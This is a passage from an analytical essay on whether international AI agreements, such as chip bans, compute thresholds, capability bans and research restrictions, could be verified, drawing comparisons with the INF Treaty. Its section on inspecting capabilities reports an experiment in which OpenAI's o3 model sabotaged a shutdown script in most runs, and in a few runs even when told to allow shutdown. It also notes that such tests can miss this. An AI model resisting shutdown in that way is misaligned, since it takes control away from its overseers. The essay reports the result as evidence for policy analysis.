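Krueger's proposal would ban owning AI chips, which avoids most of these questions. Inspectors would not need to tell training from inference, because any working AI data centre would be a violation. The proposal would also ban AI chip production, as the INF Treaty banned missile production.

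Hidden chips would remain a problem, but probably a shrinking one. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret stock would dwindle without replacements. Nitze made a similar point about hidden missiles. The chip factories would be hard to replace in secret. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the whole industry.

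Even this would not quite be a zero option, because some of the same processes also produce smartphone chips, and inspectors would have to check what the remaining factories were making. Today's AI chips are recognisable by their large, fast memory and specialised circuits, but no sharp line separates them from other advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues considered and rejected this option. They thought tracking chips and monitoring their use was feasible, and doubted that a longer breakout time was worth losing the chips' other uses. The INF Treaty required no comparable sacrifice because SS-20 missiles had no civilian use. Their decision looks weaker now than in 2025 because it depended partly on existing models being safe to run.

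### Pacing instead of stopping

Amodei rejects a halt of either kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. The essay appeared on 30 November, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. It proposes legislation with five elements:

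- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in AI companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
- measures to pace the most advanced AI development

Verification would depend mainly on the embedded evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

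People with that much access could learn far more than they could from satellite images, and a government can compel its own companies to admit them. The United States and China seem unlikely to give each other's evaluators the same access. Amodei lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps and acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. A speed limit also needs a definition of speed, and no single observation could show that a company had exceeded the limit.

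His proposal is therefore easier to start at home than a ban on chips, but harder to extend to other countries. He worries about authoritarian states mainly if they could evade a pause or refuse to join it, so he and Krueger disagree partly about how well verification can work.

### What inspectors would learn

Verification can also put the inspected country at risk. *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who regard this as an important obstacle to arms control. The transparency that assures a rival of a country's compliance "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. The FBI and the CIA worried about this in 1987, when the Soviets seemed ready to accept American inspection proposals.

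To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are computing. Daley points out that inspectors could also learn from this how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

According to research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which Daley summarises, some technologies are worse in this respect than others, depending on how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how closely the technology is integrated with civilian industry. Missile silos are distinctive and separate from civilian industry, while biotechnology is neither. Daley places AI computing between them. A large data centre is easy to see, but commercial, scientific and military work may all share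 its chips.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, similarly contrasts AI with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. A chemical weapons inspector can check whether sarin is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. People who can make that judgment are expensive to hire. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

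To protect secrets, the 2025 draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that some parties may find this unfair. The arrangement could also weaken verification where a government could most easily hide a forbidden run.

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Better analysis would help each side detect undeclared runs, but it would also let each side infer the rhythm of the other's experiments from a series of routine reports, or the reliability of its computers from their breakdowns. A government that expected this would share less data, and would have to allow for future tools that might reveal more from the data it had already shared. Sharing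 less data would increase doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification would require more access and worsen the fear of spying.

Daley proposes monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a party is complying, and that lets the party check what the system has collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

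Better monitoring could plausibly prevent an agreement, but Daley offers no case in which it did. In his main historical example, the test-ban talks of 1963, the instruments were too weak. He also describes an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Their work later became part of the verification system for a complete test ban, so better monitoring seems to have helped in that case. The conflict would probably be milder under a ban on AI chips, because inspectors would only have to establish that there were no chips at a site, not learn what chips were computing. They would still need access to any secret site where a government might be hiding chips.

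## Bans on AI capabilities and AI research

Rules on chips and training runs only indirectly address what most supporters of a halt fear, which is AI systems with dangerous abilities. Some supporters want governments to ban such systems by name. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, called for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. He runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. He describes superintelligent systems as vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's national security institutions. Countries in the agreement would forbid development at home and could use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence against outsiders who tried it. They could presumably keep less capable AI. Miotti sets no compute threshold and names no test for whether a system is superintelligent.

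### Where the line would lie

Legislators in Washington and London proposed laws of this kind in September 2026. The American bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British one, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The British government would not back it, as Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported. Campaigners and legislators have defined superintelligence in quite different ways:

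- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covers systems that could, without human direction, endanger a country's security, slip out of people's control and destabilise relations between states.
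- If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, covers any AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity.

These definitions would ban different things, because a system could match people at most office work and still be far from able to destroy humanity. Some might already cover existing models. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A lawyer could argue that Mythos therefore meets at least the first part of ControlAI's definition. The American bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical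 or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. AI companies already say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

### Why a capability is harder to inspect than a missile

An inspector could measure the stages of an SS-20 missile, but a trained AI model is a file of numbers whose outward form doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. People find out what a model can do by testing it, and tests can miss things. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists several reasons why. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, good or bad test results may not carry over to the real world, and few tests examine how a model interacts with its wider surroundings.

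The wording of a test can also change the result. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which Palisade Research tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article.) The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in only seven of 100. An inspector who made five runs with that instruction would have had about a 30% chance of seeing any sabotage. The experiment tested behaviour, but an inspector looking for a rare ability would have the same difficulty.

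A developer learns what a model can do only after training it. A government caught with a banned missile can end the breach by destroying it. Sanders and Casar likewise want a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but MIRI warns that such a system may be impossible to contain once it has been trained.

All three premises of the argument for a missile ban are therefore weaker when applied to AI capabilities. Seeing a model would not prove a breach. A model that passed a test both governments had agreed on beforehand could prove one, but a model that failed might still have the banned ability. Unlike a missile flight, testing a model would not itself be evidence of cheating. Developers can test a model inside an ordinary data centre, and inspectors would want them to check for dangerous abilities. Nitze expected hidden missiles to become less reliable without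 flight tests, but a stored model does not wear out.

Anyone violating a ban could also hide the work among the many AI systems that remained lawful. Casar said his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and assist in protein design on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

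A ban on superintelligence has one advantage over the INF Treaty. If nobody has built such a system yet, governments have no stock to declare and need not argue over its size, the way American agencies argued over the number of SS-20s. They would argue over definitions instead. The dispute about Russia's 9M729 missile concerned its range, and both sides accepted 500 kilometres as the line, but no comparable unit exists for "human cognitive performance".

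Without such a unit, inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is the difficulty the Uppsala researchers illustrated with sarin. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, points out that the inspectors' methods would also go out of date. Chemical weapons inspectors still largely use protocols from 1997, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

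### Compute as a stand-in

The web draft of the treaty avoids this judgment with a legal presumption. If a developer breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation, the parties assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then need to prove only that the training run exceeded the limits. This makes the ban much easier to verify, but inspectors are verifying a limit on compute, so the ban works only to the extent that compute predicts a model's abilities.

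MIRI defends using a training compute threshold on practical grounds. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, so it is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. Outsiders can check the figure by monitoring chips, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. MIRI calls its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble and, as a precaution, sets it well below the compute used to train the largest existing models.

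The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object in *Beyond FLOPs* that any compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output and so need far less compute. New York's AI safety law tries to address this by also covering models distilled from those above its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law has the same threshold but no such provision.

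The link also weakens over time, because better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year, based on a 2024 study. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In the most recent, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho makes a rough guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even faster fall.

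If an agreement fixes the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, better algorithms will still let developers train more capable models under it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, then after two years a run at the ceiling would match an earlier run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it falls to a tenth each year, the run would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that the largest runs had probably only recently passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The table also shows how long an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would then take to train a model as capable as an earlier 10²⁴ FLOP one, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that such a cluster needs two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

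| Yearly fall in compute needed | Earlier run that 10²⁴ FLOP matches after two years | Time on 16 chips to match an earlier 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 81 days |
| 10-fold | 10²⁶ | 7 days |
| 50-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours |

At Ho's central estimate, the 16-chip run would need only 10²² FLOP after two years and would no longer require permission. But these figures describe how quickly small developers catch up with abilities that larger models already have, so they do not show that anyone could train superintelligence on 16 chips.

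Small runs may also gain less from better algorithms than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains came from a few changes that help large runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000-fold. If so, a ceiling on compute would also limit much of the algorithmic progress that would otherwise undermine it. But none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

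Ho thinks better data, including data from larger models, may explain much of the rest. In one early case, distilling a large model into a smaller one preserved 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the compute. An agreement that left existing large models running would leave them available for distillation, although distillation alone does not make a new model more capable than the one it learns from.

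### Gains after training

A ceiling on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use much more of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the best score on the group's capability index rising by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with a rate of six points for models without this kind of reasoning. Some of the difference comes from extra training rather than from the compute used to answer questions.

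AI is also starting to speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, in a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. That is evidence of faster programming, which is only part of research. Epoch also argued in a July 2026 report that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. Even a modest speed-up would complicate a treaty, because the automated research would use chips and models that the treaty allows.

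### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement has to restrict research as well as training. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if compute requirements kept falling threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and governments would have to monitor those instead. A single discovery could also undermine the agreement with little warning. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

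Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which AI research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain lawful, but a more efficient algorithm from a drug laboratory might also help to train a general-purpose model. The body would have to keep ruling on such cases.

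To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where people who used to do restricted work are now employed. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few leading researchers. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the number of people critical to the most advanced models is probably in the hundreds. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

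Inspectors can observe jobs, spending and large experiments, but thinking and writing code leave little trace. The best hope for verifying a research ban may be that new ideas need testing at scale. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many innovations look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. A secret team without a large cluster would struggle to know which of its ideas worked. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in the larger runs that the draft permits, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned research.

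Tracking people helps least against a small group with a new approach. Scher and colleagues admit that such a project might need only a few people and commonly available hardware. Tracking people would also help less if AI did the research, and MIRI expects verification to become harder if that ability spreads.

The draft allows inspections of suspect sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. A council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The earlier web draft required only a majority of a 15-member council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that governments have tended not to demand such inspections when a great power protects the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. This would help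 inspectors find a hidden training run, but not research by two people working on a new idea.

A ban would greatly restrict freedom. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even a private citizen. It is still unsettled whether that law violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided the question. *Article IX* of the If Anyone Builds It web draft would have let inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. The November 2025 version drops whereabouts. It allows a researcher's own government to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, though an official's presence might also discourage the researcher from speaking.

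Secrets would also be harder to keep, since foreign auditors would see the work of former AI companies, and a cheat could use a detailed list of banned methods as a guide to what to try. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon has little reason to accept that tradeoff.

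### The dispute over whether inputs can be controlled

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach, calling it a category error to treat AI, a general-purpose technology, as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. They argue that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped, and that companies' proprietary models make effective verification impossible. They also expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would enforce it in the United States.

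The objection is strong against a ban defined only by capability but weaker against rules on chips, because Dodge and Hochberg's own alternative depends on controlling chips. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and say American and allied control of these could last five to ten years. Miotti cites the same narrow supply chain as a reason governments could monitor a ban. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them from a rival, they can probably track many of them for a treaty.

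Either plan could be evaded. Dodge and Hochberg describe a Singapore fraud case over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a review of tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. A treaty could prevent more evasion than export controls do if China helped to enforce it. Miotti thinks China would have reason to help, since no country gains from a technology that could overpower every government. President Trump took the opposite view in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

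Miotti accepts that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and he sees this as a reason to act quickly. A compute threshold would be more useful at the start if it were agreed early, but keeping it useful for decades would depend on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the agreement to verify.
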